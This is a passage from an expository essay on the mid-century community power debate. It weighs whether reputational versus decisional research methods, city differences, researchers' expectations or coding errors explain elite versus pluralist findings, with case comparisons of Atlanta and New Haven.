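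Polsby's criteria for key issues, which favor those with the largest effects on people and resources, are meant to prevent such arbitrary choices. They would probably rule out the garage, since a school budget distributes far more. One could also easily argue for replacing the nominations with the highway, which gives the result in the middle row. The criteria therefore narrow the range of results but don't reduce it to one. They don't specify how to choose between an issue that affects more people and one that moves more money, or how many issues are enough.

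Scott argues that researchers need to know how advantages are distributed in the society as a whole before they can tell which decisions are important. Otherwise, they may study minor decisions that the real rulers could safely leave to others. Dahl's cases in New Haven varied widely in importance, from the redevelopment of streets and squares and a proposed city charter to the introduction of eye tests in schools.

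The boundaries between issues can matter as much as the choice of issues. If the researcher in the last row of the table treats redevelopment, the highway and the garage as a single area called downtown land use, only the banker is active in more than one area, and the overlap drops from 36 percent to 9 percent. Dahl's counts are just as sensitive to how decisions are grouped. Only 6 percent of his leaders had prevailed in more than one issue-area, but 46 percent had prevailed on more than one decision. Counting by area suited his question, though a reader who sees only the 6 percent could easily think that few leaders won repeatedly.

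The period a study covers can affect its findings too. A study of New Haven that stopped in 1953, before Mayor Lee built his coalition, would have described a differently governed city. Studying more issues over a longer period reduces this problem. In *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, Schumaker analyzed 29 issues that arose in Lawrence, Kansas, between 1977 and 1987. One unusual issue can't change the result much in a set that large, though all 29 may still share a bias if researchers find them the same way, for example through newspapers.

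### Who took part, and who won

Next the researcher decides who counts as a participant. Nonprofit Quarterly describes a common version of the method, in which the people "involved" in an issue are those who made public statements, voted or attended meetings. This leaves out anyone who acted behind the scenes. It also favors people who carried out decisions over those who started them.

A broad definition of participation makes leaders look more specialized. Polsby reported pools of 131 people for education, 497 for nominations and 428 for redevelopment in New Haven. According to Erickson, these included school principals, the presidents of parent-teacher associations, convention delegates and every member of the mayor's redevelopment committees. Few school principals are likely to also be convention delegates. Suppose the researcher in the invented city adds 25 minor participants to each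 of the original four issues, none of whom takes part in any other issue. The two people with influence on more than one issue are now two out of 118, so the overlap falls from 11 percent to under 2 percent, although nobody's influence has changed.

Dahl dealt with this by counting subleaders separately. In Syracuse, New York, Linton Freeman and his colleagues tried another way to reduce the researcher's discretion. They selected 39 issues, used public documents to find the officials formally responsible for each, and asked those officials who else had taken part. They then interviewed anyone whom two people had named on the same issue, and repeated this once more, interviewing 628 people in all. The study could include people who worked in private if two participants were willing to name them, but the researchers still had to choose the issues.

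Scoring success raises further problems. A count of wins gives the same credit for eye tests in schools as for rebuilding a downtown, unless the researcher weights the issues, and any weights can be disputed. Dahl counted initiating and vetoing proposals, but people can also prevail in other ways. If a businessman persuades the mayor to propose his plan, the mayor may get the credit, and someone who gets half a proposal removed has neither initiated nor vetoed it. The advantage of Dahl's rule is that other researchers can go back to the same records and dispute who initiated what, which is much harder to do with a judge's impression of who matters.

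### A tilt and a closed door

Most of these choices make one finding more likely without ruling out the other. Asking about leaders encourages an elite finding, but the nominations may still be spread across many people. Studying three unrelated issue-areas encourages a pluralist finding, even though the same names may turn up in all three. Erickson noted in 1961 that most reputational researchers were less adamant than Hunter that the leaders they identified formed an integrated unit, so the method evidently did not force everyone who used it to the same conclusion.

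Other designs make a finding impossible. If a researcher asks only about general influence and treats the answers as one ranking, no answer can show that different people lead on different issues. A researcher who also calls the top 40 names the elite will find one in every city, because every ranking has a top 40. On the other side, a researcher who studies a single issue can't discover that anyone dominates several. One who counts only public acts can't record a private veto, and an issue that someone kept off the agenda leaves no decision to trace.

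Neither Hunter nor Dahl used a design as closed as these, since Hunter also asked about issues and Dahl looked for signs of covert control. But the sociologist L. Vaughn Blankenship, comparing the methods in 1964, wrote that each side thought the other had settled the matter in advance. According to Rice, pluralists said that their opponents had defined power as structured and then talked mostly to businessmen. Their opponents replied that anyone who studies process instead of structure will naturally find no structure. *Community Power Studies* makes the related point that both camps framed their work so narrowly that each could demonstrate its own case.

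A researcher can test how far a study's method biases its finding by moving the cut-off, dropping one issue at a time, or adding a second panel of judges, and should report how much the finding changes. These checks don't help with a closed design, which rules out some answers in advance. If judges can only rank people by general influence, adding more judges won't let them report that influence depends on the issue.

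## Did the method cause the finding, or did the cities and the researchers differ?

Knowing how a method can bias a study doesn't tell us how much of the published disagreement came from bias. Hunter might have found an elite in Atlanta by any method, and Dahl might have found dispersed power in New Haven by asking judges. At least four explanations could account for a correlation like the .38 that Aiken found between using only the reputational method and reporting a pyramid:

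- The method shapes the finding.
- Researchers' expectations shape both. Someone who expects an elite picks the reputational method, and also reads ambiguous evidence as a sign of an elite.
- Researchers used different methods in different kinds of city, and the cities really did differ.
- Reviewers miscoded the studies, so that the association exists mainly in their tables.

The second and third explanations involve a confounder, a third factor that influences both the choice of method and the finding, and so can create or hide a link between them. The usual remedy is to hold the suspected confounder constant and see whether the link remains. The first three explanations predict different results when only one thing changes at a time:

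| Cause | Only the method changes | Only the researcher's outlook changes | Only the city changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Findings differ | Findings agree | Findings agree |
| Expectations | Findings agree | Findings differ | Findings agree |
| City | Findings agree | Findings agree | Findings differ |

If miscoding caused the association between method and finding, the association should shrink when someone recodes the findings without knowing which method each researcher used.

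A finding can have more than one cause, and researchers' expectations may affect it only through their choice of method, as in Walton's chain from discipline to method to finding. In that case, a sociologist who expected to find an elite chose to ask about reputations, and that method led to the finding of an elite. This is still a method effect, because the same sociologist would have gotten a different result with a different method. Expectations are a rival explanation only to the extent that the sociologist would have reported an elite even with a different method.

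### How city size could produce the whole pattern

Suppose a reviewer has coded 50 studies, each of a different town or city, and that 25 used the reputational method and 25 the decisional method. Suppose also that power is pyramidal in 80 percent of the small towns and 20 percent of the large cities, and that every researcher reports it correctly. However, the reputational researchers mostly worked in small towns and the decisional researchers mostly in large cities.

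| | Pyramidal, reputational studies | Pyramidal, decisional studies |
|---|---|---|
| Small towns | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Large cities | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 17 of 25 (68%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |

The two methods give identical results within each size group, but combining the groups in the bottom row produces a correlation of .36 between method and finding, almost the same as Aiken's. If the method had shaped the findings, the two methods would have given different results in both upper rows.

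Confounding can also hide an effect of the method. If reputational researchers had favored large cities, where pyramids were rare, the bottom row could have shown little or no effect even if their method exaggerated the power of elites a good deal.

The best-known cases give some reason to doubt that reputational researchers kept to small places. They studied Atlanta, Seattle, Dallas and San Diego, all larger than New Haven or Syracuse, where political scientists traced decisions. They also studied Ypsilanti, a small industrial city in Michigan, and a handful of famous studies isn't a representative sample. But anyone who explains the whole association by city size has to show that the reputational studies were concentrated in smaller towns, and these examples don't support that.

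Nobody assigned methods to cities at random, so the two groups of cities could also have differed in ways other than size. Hunter chose Atlanta with a question about its rulers already in mind. If other researchers chose towns because they suspected that a few people ran them, reputational studies would have found many elites even if the method had no effect. Political scientists often studied the city nearest their own university. New Haven, Syracuse and Lawrence all have large universities, which are rich, well connected and not owned by local businessmen. Power might therefore be spread more widely there than in a town with one dominant employer, though three examples can't establish this.

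### Do cities really differ?

Differences between cities can explain some of the association only if power is more concentrated in some cities than in others. Several researchers in the late 1960s and early 1970s stopped asking who governs and looked for the local conditions that go with concentrated or dispersed power.

Terry Clark published one such analysis in 1971, and Michael Grimes, Charles Bonjean and Robert Lineberry published another in 1972. Lyon compared the two in his University of Houston sociology thesis, *Community structure and leadership structure*, and repeated parts of both on 39 communities, using the original statistical procedures. He confirmed their major findings. Leadership was more decentralized in communities with larger populations, and the correlations were statistically significant. With 39 cases, a correlation must reach about .32 to be significant by the usual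 test, so the link with population size was probably at least moderate. Grimes sat on Lyon's thesis committee, so this wasn't a replication by an outsider.

Lyon concluded, however, that population and other demographic characteristics don't predict the structure of leadership efficiently, and that earlier research had perhaps overemphasized them. His best predictor was a political one, Lineberry and Edmund Fowler's index of "reformism", which measures how far a city has adopted the institutions that American municipal reformers favored: an appointed city manager, elections without party labels, and council members elected citywide. Lyon consistently found that more reformed cities had less decentralized leadership.

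According to Aiken and Alford's *Community Structure and Mobilization* (1968), Clark had reported a similar link in 1968. One plausible reason is that parties and neighborhoods in an unreformed city can each elect their own representatives, who can then bargain with or block the others. New Haven had at least one of the features that would lead Lyon to expect dispersed power, since its parties competed throughout the period Dahl described.

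Aiken and Alford also suggest why size should matter. They think of a city as a set of "centers of power", such as a corporation, the medical society, the city government or a coalition of neighborhood groups, that each tend to act as a unit on many issues. Any two centers may also have an "interface", a history of exchanging favors, money or information. A city with 10 centers has 45 possible pairs, and a city with 25 has 300. If each city has 20 working interfaces, they link 44 percent of the pairs in the first and 7 percent in the second. Aiken and Alford argue that the more centers a city has, the less likely it is that one of them can dominate an issue.

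Their evidence for this is indirect. They took all 676 American cities with more than 25,000 people in 1960 and recorded how much federal anti-poverty money per head each had obtained by June 1966. Larger cities, and cities that had reached 10,000 people earlier, obtained more, even after the researchers allowed for the form of government, the size of its bureaucracy, and the population's needs and ethnic makeup. They treated size and age as crude signs of how many centers of power a city had. But they didn't count the centers, and a large old city might win grants for other reasons, such as long experience dealing with Washington.

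### A check from outside the dispute

The federal money also provides a measure independent of the disputed methods, because neither sociologists nor political scientists decided how much a city received. If the published findings about power merely reflected each researcher's procedure, they should not help predict what happened in the city afterward.

Aiken (1969) made this comparison in *Community Power and Community Mobilization* while asking a different question: whether it mattered to a city if a few people held power or many did. He used studies of 31 American communities to build a scale of how diffuse power was in each. He then related the scale to each city's participation in four federal programs: public housing, urban renewal, Model Cities and the war on poverty. Cities with more diffuse power participated more.

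This suggests that the published findings contain some information about the cities, but the evidence is modest. Aiken and Alford call the relationship relatively weak and report correlations between .16 and .43. With 31 communities, chance alone could easily produce the lower figure, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of about –.21 to .49. The interval for the upper figure is about .09 to .68.

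The correlations could also arise even if none of the findings about power were valid. Suppose the decisional researchers always reported dispersed power, whatever the truth, and mostly studied large cities. Because large cities obtained more federal money, the "dispersed" cities would have received more money even though the label reflected only the researcher's method. Aiken's result therefore rules out a pure method effect only if researchers used each method in a roughly similar mix of large and small cities.

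He describes the 31 communities as the subjects of decision-making studies. If that means studies that traced decisions, the method hardly varied among them, so differences in method could not have produced the correlation. But people used the phrase loosely, and Hunter's own book was subtitled *A Study of Decision Makers*.

Amos Hawley's 1963 study of urban renewal seems to contradict Aiken's findings. Hawley measured the concentration of power by counting the managers, officials and business proprietors in a city's population, rather than by asking judges or studying decisions. He considered power concentrated where these groups made up a small share, and those cities had done more urban renewal. Aiken found more renewal where power was diffuse. Aiken and Alford think the conflict is more apparent than real. Still, a measure taken from the census can be as debatable as a list of reputations,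 because a city with few managers might have a small ruling group or might just have large factories.

In *Community or Communities?*, Clark says that most writers on community power treated "the community" as one kind of thing and grouped together places with widely differing functions. A commuter suburb and a mining town may both have 30,000 people, but people in the suburb may do most of their business, and have most of their disputes, somewhere else. Clark proposed sorting communities by function first. If studies were matched only by size, a reviewer could mistake real differences between cities for an effect of the method.

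### What the researchers expected

Both camps openly stated strong expectations about power. Hunter, quoted by Dickens and colleagues, called his starting assumptions "self-evident propositions" that formed "a mental backdrop" to his fieldwork. The sociologist Robert Lynd wrote in 1957 that organized power exists "always and everywhere". Polsby, on the other side, held that a researcher has no right to presume anything about the structure of power. According to the political scientist Richard Merelman, the pluralists objected to their opponents' premises as well as their methods, and thought that both had predisposed them to find elites.

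Researchers' expectations are hard to separate from their methods because the two largely coincided. *Community Power Studies* points out that the differences between the disciplines overlap with ideological differences. David Ricci, a political scientist quoted by Dickens and colleagues, argued that researchers who wanted an unfavorable portrait of politics would study reputations or positions, while those who wanted to defend politics would study decisions.

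Dickens and colleagues gave both disciplines a questionnaire that bears on one part of this question, whether the disciplines' outlooks differ. Faculty and graduate students at the University of Kansas rated how strongly they agreed with 16 statements about power in America. Dickens and colleagues then ranked all the respondents, who also included economists and philosophers, by total score and split them at the median.

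| Discipline | More elitist half | More pluralist half |
|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 25 (69%) | 11 (31%) |
| Political science | 5 (19%) | 22 (81%) |
| Economics and philosophy | 22 (52%) | 20 (48%) |

For the two disciplines in the dispute, the correlation between discipline and outlook is .50, higher than Aiken's .38 between method and finding. The respondents' parents' occupations and the size of the place where they grew up made no clear difference. So the training or the choice of discipline seems to matter more than background, though we can't tell from the study which. A student who already distrusts elites may be more likely to choose sociology.

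These results call for caution. "More elitist" means only that someone scored above the middle of this group, not that they agreed with Hunter. About nine in ten sociologists returned the questionnaire, but only 27 of the 62 political scientists did, and those who didn't may have held different views. All the respondents were at one university, and the authors warn against generalizing from them. The survey appeared in 1976, more than twenty years after Hunter's book. By then sociology students had been reading about power elites for a generation, so their attitudes may be partly a result of the controversy rather than its cause.

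More importantly, the survey didn't ask anyone to study a city. An expectation can bias a finding only if it affects what a researcher does or how they read the evidence. A reviewer could check for this by looking at researchers who used the other discipline's usual method. If political scientists who used the reputational method found pyramids as often as sociologists who used it, outlook had little effect of its own. If sociologists who traced decisions still found pyramids more often than political scientists who did the same, outlook probably had some effect. Few researchers switched methods this way, so the comparison would rest on a small number of studies.

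Walton subtitled his paper on discipline and method *A Note on the Sociology of Knowledge*, and several people took up this theme. In 1968, Clark, W. Kornblum, H. Bloom and S. Tobias published an article on the "role and limitations" of the sociology of knowledge in this field. They emphasized its limitations, and Dickens and colleagues contrast their dissent with the other reviews. S. H. Hildahl joined the exchange in 1970 with *A Note on … a Note on the Sociology of Knowledge*.

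Clark and his coauthors disagree with Aiken about whether the association exists at all. Such a disagreement can arise by chance. If the true correlation across all possible studies were .38, a reviewer with a random 30 of them would fail to find a statistically significant association almost half the time. Reviewers in this field worked with small, overlapping sets of studies and made their own judgments about what each one had found, so some of them could easily have seen a pattern where others saw none. A null result should therefore lower our confidence in the association, but it isn't enough to cancel the positive results of Walton, Gilbert and Aiken.

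### Errors in the coding

Those judgments about what each study had found could themselves introduce error. Michael Nelson wrote a master's thesis on whether community power structure was "fact or artifact", and in 1974 he published an article in *Social Forces* on the validity of these secondary analyses, meaning whether a reviewer's code for a study reflects what its author found.

Careless coding would not explain the association between method and finding, because random errors make a correlation look weaker. If reviewers got one finding in ten wrong at random, a true correlation of about .48 would appear in their tables as the published .38.

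Coding errors that lean one way are more serious. A reviewer who knows that a study used the reputational method may expect a pyramid and resolve an ambiguous case accordingly. This could happen with Given and Mitchell's six Riverview leaders, who held overlapping board seats. In one version of Aiken's results, 18 of 24 reputational studies and 12 of 33 others were pyramidal. Suppose that reviewers had miscoded six of these studies because of what they expected, wrongly labeling three reputational studies pyramidal and missing three pyramids among the others.

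| | Pyramidal, reputational only | Pyramidal, anything else | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coded | 18 of 24 (75%) | 12 of 33 (36%) | .38 |
| With six codes corrected | 15 of 24 (63%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | .17 |

Errors in six of the 57 codes would account for more than half of the correlation if all six went in the same direction. There is no reason to think that Aiken made these particular errors. But the reviewers coded the findings from whole books and articles, in which the method is usually obvious from the first chapter, so it would have been hard for them to code the findings without knowing the method.

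### Why 55 communities are not 55 cases

Walton's 55 communities came from only 33 studies, which means many of them shared an author and a questionnaire with others. Erickson, for example, reported that business occupations were dominant among the influential people in his six cities, which varied widely in size. That may be because the cities were alike or because he asked about influence in the same way in all of them, but counting each city separately treats it as independent evidence about the method.

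Counting communities instead of studies can create an association between method and finding where none exists. Suppose five of ten reputational studies and five of ten decisional studies find a pyramid, so that method and finding are unrelated. Suppose also that one of the reputational studies that found a pyramid covers six towns and finds one in each, while the other nineteen studies cover one town each. Counted by community, 10 of 15 reputational cases are pyramidal (67 percent), against 5 of 10 decisional cases (50 percent). The 17-point gap arises only because one study is counted six times.

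Repeated results from one study also make a review look more precise than it is. The size of this error depends on how similar the findings within each study are and how many towns it covers. Suppose 27 of the 33 studies covered one town each, four covered four towns each and two covered six each, for a total of 55. If the findings for any two towns in the same study had a correlation of .5, the 55 communities would carry about as much information as 28 independent ones. If all the towns in a study always had the same finding, the figure would drop to about 19. That is fewer than the number of studies because the two largest would supply more than a fifth of the cases but only two independent findings. A reviewer can avoid this by counting each study once, or by giving each town in a six-town study a weight of one-sixth.

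Counting studies instead of towns still doesn't make the cases fully independent, since Polsby and Wolfinger, for instance, were Dahl's students. Ten decisional studies by one teacher's students are weaker evidence than ten by unconnected researchers, just as six towns in one study are weaker evidence than six separate studies.

### How much of the method effect survives

City differences can't easily explain all of Aiken's correlation. If the type of city were the only reason why method and finding went together, the correlation between them would be the product of two others: the correlation of city type with method, and of city type with finding. In the invented table of small towns and large cities both were .6, which gives .36. Other values give the following results:

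| City type and finding | City type and method .2 | City type and method .4 | City type and method .6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .35 | .07 | .14 | .21 |
| .50 | .10 | .20 | .30 |
| .65 | .13 | .26 | .39 |

Only the last cell reaches .38. It would require the kind of city to strongly predict both the power structure researchers found there and the method they used. Lyon's verdict on population size as a predictor makes the bottom row unlikely for size alone, though a combination of size, reformism, economic function and region might predict the power structure that strongly. The reputational studies in several large cities suggest that method and size were not very closely related, and there is no obvious reason why sociologists should have preferred reformed cities. A reasonable guess is that city differences account for between .05 and .20 of the .38.

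The effects of researchers' expectations and biased coding are harder to put limits on. Sociologists and political scientists brought different outlooks to the work, and in most of the published studies outlook and method changed together, so cross-tabulation cannot fully separate them. Some of the apparent method effect that remains after allowing for differences between cities therefore probably comes from how researchers interpreted their evidence, and some from how reviewers interpreted the researchers. Random coding errors would have the opposite effect, making the method effect look smaller than it is.

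The evidence favors a method effect that is real but smaller than the association in the reviews, perhaps about half its size. This is a judgment rather than an estimate from data. A correlation of .2 would mean, for example, that 60 percent of reputational studies and 40 percent of others reported a pyramid in cities that were otherwise alike. That difference would matter to anyone relying on a single study, but it would not support writers who said that the method determined the answer. It would also be hard to detect. In a random sample of 57 independent studies, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of .2 runs from about –.06 to .44, so even a reviewer with perfectly coded studies could not have been sure that the method had any effect.

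## What happens when two methods are used on the same city?

When a researcher uses two methods in the same city, the population, economy, form of government and every other feature of the place stay the same. A reviewer who compares studies of different cities can adjust only for features that someone has recorded. If the reputational method points to an elite in a city and the decisional method points to dispersed power there, the difference must come from something other than the city itself.

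Different findings about the same city don't have to come from the method, though. The studies may be ten years apart, and power may have shifted in between. The research teams may have different expectations. They may also define a leader differently, as someone who could get a thing done by trying or as someone who actually did it. Penn State Extension's *Identifying Local Power Structures to Facilitate Community Development* describes another definition, which credits power to people who hold office in several voluntary associations.

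If one team uses both methods in the same months, the team and the date are constant as well as the city. But the team knows the first result while it interprets the second, and it may rely on the same informants for both. In many studies that combined the methods, the judges who named the leaders also named the important issues, so agreement between the two methods' results is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were separate.

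### Measuring the overlap between two lists

Most of these comparisons are made by counting the names that appear on both lists. There are several ways to turn that count into a percentage. In the invented city described earlier, judges named six leaders, 18 people were decisive on at least one of four issues, and four people were on both lists.

| Question | Calculation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
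| How many of the reputed leaders were decisive? | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| How many of the decisive people had the reputation? | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| How many of all the people named were on both lists? | 4 of 20 | 20% |

Both defenders and critics of the reputational method could find support in these results, because two-thirds of the leaders it identified did make decisions, but it missed more than three-quarters of the people who made them.

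The lengths of the lists also limit how much they can overlap. Six reputed leaders can make up at most a third of 18 decisive people. Some researchers therefore report the overlap as a share of the shorter list, which is the largest overlap possible. That share is 67 percent here, but it doesn't show how many people the shorter list leaves out.

Some overlap also arises by chance, especially in a small town. If two researchers each draw ten names at random from the 30 people active in a town's public life, they will share three or four on average. If they draw from 175 people, the number on Hunter's starting lists in Atlanta, they will usually share one or none. An overlap of four names would therefore be unremarkable in the small town but strong evidence of agreement in the larger city.

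### One team, several methods

*Locating leaders in local communities* (Freeman, Fararo and Bloomberg, 1963) compared several ways of identifying leaders in Syracuse. The study covered 39 issues and included 628 interviews, giving it a much broader record of participation than Dahl's three issue-areas in New Haven. But a broad record includes many people who mattered only once, on a single issue. If judges had named 40 leaders, and all 40 had been interviewed, they would still have made up only 6 percent of the 628 interviewees. A researcher has to rank the participants and choose a cut-off to compare them fairly with the judges' list.

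L. Vaughn Blankenship compared reputation with action in two small communities in New York State. Rice quotes his conclusion that the two measures produced "considerable overlap" and that reputation and action were "joined". Rice infers from this that similar results appear whenever researchers use two or more methods. Two communities are too few to support such a broad rule, especially since small places produce more overlap by chance. It is also unclear which of the percentages above Blankenship meant by "considerable".

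Blankenship's comparison came out of a larger study of the same two towns, which Robert Presthus published in 1964 as *Men at the Top*. Presthus distinguished a one-dimensional power structure, in which a single group leads, from a multidimensional one. Given and Mitchell group his work with two other studies of small rural places, and all three reported that a coalition of a few influential people controlled many areas of community life. Rice lists Presthus among the researchers who traced decisions, a method usually associated with pluralist findings. The two towns are therefore an exception, which is what one would expect if power really is more concentrated in small towns.

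In *Economic Dominance and Community Power in a Middle-Sized City*, Clelland (1960) used all three methods to study Lansing, Michigan. He listed the people who held the top formal posts in the major businesses, whom he called "economic dominants". A panel of expert judges named the "public leaders". He then reconstructed several community issues and projects to see who had influenced them.

In Lansing, few people outside the judges' list turned out to be influential, and the economic dominants on the list were among the most influential people. The reputational method therefore seems to have missed few important participants there, which answers one of its critics' main worries. This result doesn't show how many of the public leaders had little to do with any decision, because a list that includes every decision-maker can also include many bystanders.

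The comparison also has a weakness in its sources. In his acknowledgments, Clelland thanks the public leaders for the information he needed to reconstruct the issues. This means that people the judges had already picked were describing who had mattered, and they may have remembered their own part and their friends' better than anyone else's. Reconstructing the issues from minutes and newspapers, or from interviews with the losing side, would have been a harder test.

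Given and Mitchell compared reputation with formal posts in their two small Ohio towns to see whether reputed leaders had influence in business, civic organizations, schools and local government. For the civic part, they chose six organizations but used only three. They left out the Lions and Kiwanis clubs because none of the reputed leaders belonged, and the Junior Chamber of Commerce because the leaders were too old to join. A reader who sees only the remaining three will think reputation and civic position were more closely connected than they were.

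Different methods can agree in a large city as well as in small towns. According to Domhoff, a 1963 study of Dallas by Carol Thometz found that the reputational, positional and decisional methods all led to the same conclusion.

Guseman and Hall (1977) give a more cautious summary in *Identification of Minority Community Leadership for Involvement in Transportation Project Planning*, which reviewed the three methods for the Texas highway department, which wanted to know whom to consult about new roads. They write that the methods usually do not identify exactly the same people but normally agree substantially about the top leaders.

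This is to be expected, because someone nearly everybody names will probably appear on any reasonable list, while one or two mentions can decide whether people near the cut-off are included. Given and Mitchell's six reputed leaders in Riverview received 13, 10, 10, 8, 8 and 4 mentions from 18 respondents. Raising the minimum from four mentions to five would have removed only the last of them, and the other five would have stayed on the list even with a minimum of eight.

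Two methods can agree on a community's top leaders only if it has some. Guseman and Hall also studied a black neighborhood in a large Texas city, where residents were fighting a freeway widening. They interviewed 70 residents and 20 activists and found few general leaders, which they attribute to the neighborhood's close ties to decision-making in the wider metropolis. In a place like that, a list of general leaders is less likely to match a list of activists on one issue.

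Other studies kept the method and changed the city. In Lansing, Clelland repeated much of Schulze's earlier study of Cibola. The heads of Cibola's major businesses had largely withdrawn from public life and left it to a separate group of leaders, but many of their counterparts in Lansing were still public leaders. Clelland also describes work by Delbert Miller, who broadly followed Hunter's procedure in an American city and an English one. Businessmen made up two-thirds of the most influential people in the American city and a quarter in the English one. The reputational method could evidently detect differences between cities, though different judges may also have meant different things by influence.

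### Atlanta again: Hunter and Jennings

M. Kent Jennings began his study of Atlanta as a graduate student in political science and published it in 1964 as *Community Influentials*. Rice reports that Jennings found pluralism where Hunter had found elitism, while Domhoff calls the study a complete vindication of Hunter. They can disagree so sharply because Jennings's results bear separately on Hunter's list of leaders and on his account of how those leaders ruled.

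The evidence for the list is strong. Jennings's pilot study produced 59 names, and his main study recovered 57 of them, so his procedure gave nearly the same answer twice. More importantly, Domhoff reports that those 57 names included 23 of the top 27 (85 percent) from Hunter's study, even though Jennings had no wish to prove Hunter right. The same 23 people make up only 40 percent of Jennings's 57 names, partly because his list was longer. Even if all 27 had appeared on it, they would have made up only 47 percent. Some of the other names may also have been further down Hunter's list.

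Both lists came from asking people about reputations, so their agreement mainly shows that the method is reliable. Jennings compared methods by checking the reputed leaders against particular issue areas, and found that most had been influential in at least one. Those with the highest reputations also appeared to have more actual influence than those ranked below them. Jennings concluded that the reputational technique was neither as infallible as its supporters claimed nor as misleading as its critics insisted, and that it "serves to locate people of consequence in community decision making."

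But influence in at least one area is an easy standard to meet. A banker who decided the location of a highway and a school superintendent who decided the school budget would both meet it. Hunter had claimed that a top group of policy-makers, most of them businessmen, set the city's policy. If most of Jennings's leaders were influential in only one area, he could confirm nearly all the names and still reject that claim.

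Jennings and Domhoff also disagree about who belongs to the economic elite. Jennings found that most reputed leaders were not among his "economic dominants", a category that, in Domhoff's account, mostly covered manufacturers and the local managers of national corporations. Domhoff thinks the people who matter in a city are instead those who profit when downtown land becomes more valuable, and that branch managers have little stake in this. By Jennings's figures, 30 percent of the reputed leaders were in commerce, 15 percent in finance and 15 percent in manufacturing, so at least 60 percent were in business if the categories don't overlap. Another 34 percent were professionals or public administrators, some of whom Domhoff suspects were corporate lawyers. He asked Jennings for the names to check, but Jennings declined.

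Jennings's list included two black leaders, one woman and one labor leader, while Hunter's top list had no black leaders. The difference could reflect a change in the city, a different panel or a slightly broader idea of leadership. We can't tell which, because more than a decade separates Hunter's fieldwork from Jennings's book.

Clarence Stone, a political scientist, later studied Atlanta by tracing decisions in the city's urban renewal program from 1950 to 1970, with the dispute between Hunter and Dahl in mind. In Domhoff's summary, downtown businesses wanted to expand into neighborhoods where poor black residents lived. They worked through the Central Atlanta Improvement Association, which was behind the growth plan that nearly all of Hunter's leaders had named as a main issue. Association members sat on the city's housing authority and on a citizens' committee for renewal. City officials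 helped the business groups stay united and discouraged the neighborhood groups, while the mayor, a former downtown businessman, stayed in the background.

This is better support for Hunter than Jennings's list of names, because it comes from records of what people did. But it covers only urban renewal, where downtown business would be expected to be strong in any city, so it can't show that the same people also led on schools or policing. Hunter returned in the early 1970s and found that physical growth was still the leaders' main concern, now in the form of rapid transit, a new airport and a convention center. But the city had changed since his first study, and a forum with both black and white members had replaced the old private discussion clubs.

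### New Haven again: Dahl and Domhoff

Domhoff challenged Dahl's account of New Haven in a 1978 book and later extended the argument with new archival research. Dahl gave him the transcripts of the original interviews, so Domhoff, unusually for a critic, could work from much of the same evidence. The dispute is partly about how far the city's social and business elites overlapped and partly about who started urban renewal.

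Dahl's lists of 231 social and 238 economic notables had only 24 names in common, about 10 percent of either list. Domhoff redrew both. For the social list, he replaced attendance at the debutante ball with membership in any of three private clubs, which gave him about 1,350 families. For the economic list, he looked for law firms, and companies with at least $1 million in assets, that were linked by shared board members. This gave him 319 local directors and law partners, 56 percent of whom belonged to at least one of the clubs. At the First New Haven National Bank, the most connected of these businesses, 24 of the 25 directors were club members.

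Dahl reported a 10 percent overlap between his social and business lists, and Domhoff reported 56 percent, because they stopped their lists at different points. Domhoff's social list was nearly six times as long as Dahl's, and his business list was about a third longer. If the overlap had grown in proportion to both lists, Dahl's 24 people would have become about 188, close to the roughly 179 that Domhoff found. The two researchers therefore found almost the same degree of connection between social standing and business.

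Dahl's figure could support the argument that the business leaders were mostly outside high society, and Domhoff's that they were mostly inside it. Which argument is more convincing depends on whether a few hundred families at a ball or over a thousand in the clubs are a better measure of the upper class. Domhoff's case is reasonable. He cites an earlier study that ranked New Haven families by their clubs, and 70 percent of the people who attended the ball in 1958 and 1959 belonged to one of his three clubs. But his broader definition also makes the upper class a less exclusive group.

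Domhoff describes two overlaps of similar proportions differently, calling one large and the other small. He justifies his choice of clubs partly by the "large overlap" in their membership, which supported his argument. The country club, with some 650 local members, and the Graduate Club, with just over 400, had 56 members in common, a little under 6 percent of everyone who belonged to either. Domhoff calls the overlap between Dahl's two lists small, and that overlap counted against Domhoff's argument. The 24 people on both lists were a little over 5 percent of everyone on either.

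Neither figure shows who governed. Domhoff's more serious challenge is about decisions. He found in the archives that a Yale trustee had lobbied the federal government for urban renewal money and that the Chamber of Commerce fully supported the program. Domhoff adds that the business network shared many directors with the Chamber, so he sees the Chamber's support as the network's own. This would undermine Dahl's view that the mayor and his aides started renewal and then persuaded business to support it.

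Domhoff also found in the interview transcripts that Harold Grabino, a lawyer at the city's redevelopment agency, had told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing got done without the First New Haven National Bank, which he placed at the top of the power structure. The assistant noted that this sounded like a quotation from Hunter. Grabino's remark can be reconciled with Dahl's account, because Dahl accepted that business could often block what it disliked, and a bank whose support everyone needs isn't necessarily the kind of secret group he had looked for and not found. But the remark fits Domhoff's account at least as well, and Dahl's team evidently didn't give it much weight.

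The pluralists' general answer to evidence like Domhoff's club lists was that people's backgrounds and careers don't directly reveal what they decide. Two men can belong to the same club and want different things from city hall. Stone writes that Dahl thought New Haven's major groups shared basic beliefs, which allowed a skillful mayor to pursue large projects. On this view, the Chamber backed Mayor Lee on renewal because it agreed with him. According to Domhoff, the pluralists answered the findings from Atlanta and Dallas by saying that Southern cities were unusual, and they kept referring back to New Haven.

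Evidence of support alone can't easily refute the appeal to consensus, because people support what they like as well as what they have ordered. The lobbying by a Yale trustee is better evidence because it concerns who acted to obtain the money. It shows that people outside the mayor's office did important work for the program. To show that they directed it, Domhoff would also need cases in which they and the mayor wanted different things and the mayor gave way. He claims that downtown interests had one related success, when they persuaded the state to build a highway that its own highway officials opposed. But the state's engineers were the ones who lost that dispute, and the mayor may well have wanted the road too.

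Dahl and Domhoff both studied urban renewal in New Haven by reconstructing decisions, partly from the same interviews, but they disagreed about who was in charge. The choice between the reputational and decisional methods can't explain this disagreement. Domhoff had more documents, and he was looking for a business elite. The case is evidence that a researcher's expectations and sources affect the findings even when the method is much the same.

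### The same leaders, but how much power?

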